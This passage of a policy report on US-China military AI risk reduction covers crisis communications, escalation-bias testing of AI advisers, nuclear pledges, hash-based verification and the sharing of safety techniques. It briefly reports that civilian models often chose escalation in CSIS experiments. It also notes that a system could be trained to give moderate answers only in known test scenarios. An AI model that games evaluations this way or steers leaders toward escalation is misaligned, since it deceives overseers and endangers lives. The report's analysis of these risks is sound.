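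Crisis calls also help only if the other side answers. The Pentagon said China declined a call between the two defence ministers in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Because AI can now imitate voices, Kahl wants the two countries to agree on ways to confirm that a message is genuine and to promise not to fake messages.

The United States and China could test AI systems that advise leaders and commanders in a crisis for bias towards escalation. CSIS, whose experiments found that several civilian models often chose escalation, proposes that both governments run such tests on any AI used for nuclear, military or crisis decisions before deploying it. The tests would also look for bias towards particular countries, false statements under uncertainty, and vulnerability to manipulation. Neither side would have to share its model or code.

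The governments could agree on a set of invented crises and each test its own systems on them. Sharing the results would be much riskier than sharing the scenarios. If Beijing learned that American software nearly always recommended restraint, it might expect to face less retaliation for provocations. But if the two sides disclosed only that they had run the tests, each would have to take the other's word for it. Developers could also train a system to give moderate answers in the known scenarios without making it any safer in a real crisis.

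Extending the 2024 nuclear pledge would require little more than another promise. Sun wants other nuclear powers to join it and thinks it could also cover non-nuclear systems with a strong deterrent effect. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, and suggests instead examining each step in a nuclear decision and agreeing where AI should not be used. Kahl would add a promise not to use AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command systems.

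Kahl's promise would be valuable but hard to enforce, because a hacker who breaks into a command network to spy on it may look just like one preparing to disable it. His proposal on routine encounters seems more practical, because it covers a limited number of situations that both militaries already train crews for. But a captain might have to turn off the automatic mode of her ship's defensive guns during an encounter, and she would want to turn it back on as soon as she suspected an attack.

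### Whether technical verification could work

Inspectors might be able to check that software is unchanged without having to read it. A cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. China could give American inspectors the hash of the software it had approved for a drone, and the inspectors could later compare it with the hash of the software on drones at a base.

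Suppose China has 1,000 such drones and has secretly removed the approval step from 50 of them. If inspectors check 20 drones at random, they have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one altered drone. But if China has a day's notice, it can reload the approved software on all 50 and the chance falls to zero. China could also hide a second computer in the drone, or build a device that always displays the right hash.

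A matching hash would show only that the software had not changed, not that it was safe or required human approval. Someone both sides trusted would have to examine the original code to establish those things. Every legitimate update would also need a new hash, which could mean frequent paperwork for software that changes every month.

A tamper-evident log could record each approval and its time. Each entry would contain the hash of the one before it, so nobody could later delete an approval without detection. After an accident, the log might help investigators determine whether a person had authorised a shot. But it would reveal how a military fights, and it would not show whether the officer had looked carefully at the target.

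These methods are therefore more likely to work for a few systems that rarely change, such as software in a nuclear warning centre, than for thousands of cheap drones. But both governments would be especially reluctant to let inspectors into nuclear warning centres.

### Whether to share safety techniques with a rival

Sharing safety techniques with a rival can also make its weapons more effective. If American engineers helped the PLA stop its drones from confusing fishing boats with landing craft, the drones would kill fewer fishermen but also hit more landing craft.

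The argument for sharing safety techniques with a rival is that its accidents can kill your own people. Sheehan suggests comparing how much a technique improves safety with how much it improves capability. He would probably want even an adversary to adopt one that made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable. He admits that safety and capability can be hard to separate, since working out how to test for a dangerous ability can be close to working out how to build it.

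Whether a country should share a safety technique with a rival depends on the system, as an invented example shows. Suppose a fault in the rival's warning software has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of starting a war, and sharing the technique would halve that chance. The annual risk of accidental war would fall by 0.25 percentage points. Suppose sharing would also make the rival 2 percentage points more likely to win a war that began for other reasons, and such a war has a 2 per cent chance of starting each year. The annual risk of losing such a war would rise by only 0.04 percentage points, so sharing would be worthwhile if losing a war and starting one by accident were about equally bad.

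Sharing might do more harm than good for the drones. If their mistakes had only a 0.02 per cent chance of starting a war, halving that chance would lower it by 0.01 points a year. If the better drones made the rival 5 points more likely to win, the loss would be 0.1 points. The United States and China therefore have a better case for sharing ways to prevent false nuclear warnings than ways to improve targeting.

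Some techniques fall in between. A drone that aborts when it loses its communications link is safer and usually less capable, so a rival that adopted this safeguard would gain little military advantage. The lower capability might also make the rival unwilling to adopt it.

### The case for testing whatever the rival does

Neither government needs an agreement to test its own weapons. Sheehan calls his version of this approach "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would reduce the risks because it believed doing so served its own security, regardless of what the other did. He regards binding agreements as a possible bonus and thinks the most important decisions will be domestic.

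For military AI, this argument is strongest when a failure would first harm the system's owner. A targeting tool that mistakes friendly troops for enemies harms the military that bought it, even if the enemy's tool is worse. The Pentagon could likewise adopt CSIS's tests for escalation bias without waiting for China.

Apart from any delay, the main limitation of unilateral testing is that it does not protect a country from its rival's mistakes or show the rival how careful the country has been. Sheehan thinks leaders who know nothing about the other side's testing will understandably assume the worst. A government that wants to reassure its rival therefore has to disclose some of its testing.

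### Whether talks are a way to slow the other side

American sceptics worry that Beijing would use talks to hold Washington back. Wong and Fedasiuk similarly see Chinese diplomacy on AI as a bid for advantage. This worry is more justified for binding limits than for talks. If both countries promised to delay a new weapon, Congress, courts and journalists might expose an American violation, while the PLA could break the promise in secret. The delay would then mainly affect the United States.

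Beijing could also demand something in return for safety measures. Sheehan, who supports talks, says the United States should walk away if China offers to do more on safety only in exchange for weaker controls on advanced chips. He thinks a government that improved safety as a reluctant concession would not do it well. Holding the AI dialogue within trade talks makes such a bargain easier to propose.

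Some evidence suggests that talks with China don't prevent Washington from competing. The Commerce Department imposed major new limits on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. American officials may still hold back in other cases to protect a summit.

Chinese experts also suspect Washington of using security and safety to justify containing China. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings, complains that the United States increasingly treats AI as a race to win. She points to export controls, investment restrictions and technology alliances, and warns that this attitude could make safety cooperation politically difficult. An American request for details about PLA tests could easily look like espionage to Beijing.

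Both suspicions are plausible, partly because a state can want both safer AI and an advantage. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can support. He thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks.

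The two governments could learn something about each other's motives by starting with measures that don't delay any weapon. An agreement to report an accidental attack within 30 minutes, or to exchange methods for detecting false missile warnings, would give neither side much of a lead. American sceptics would have a stronger case if Beijing refused such an agreement unless Washington relaxed its chip controls. If Washington demanded details about PLA weapons that it wouldn't provide about its own, Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect that Washington wanted intelligence more than safety.
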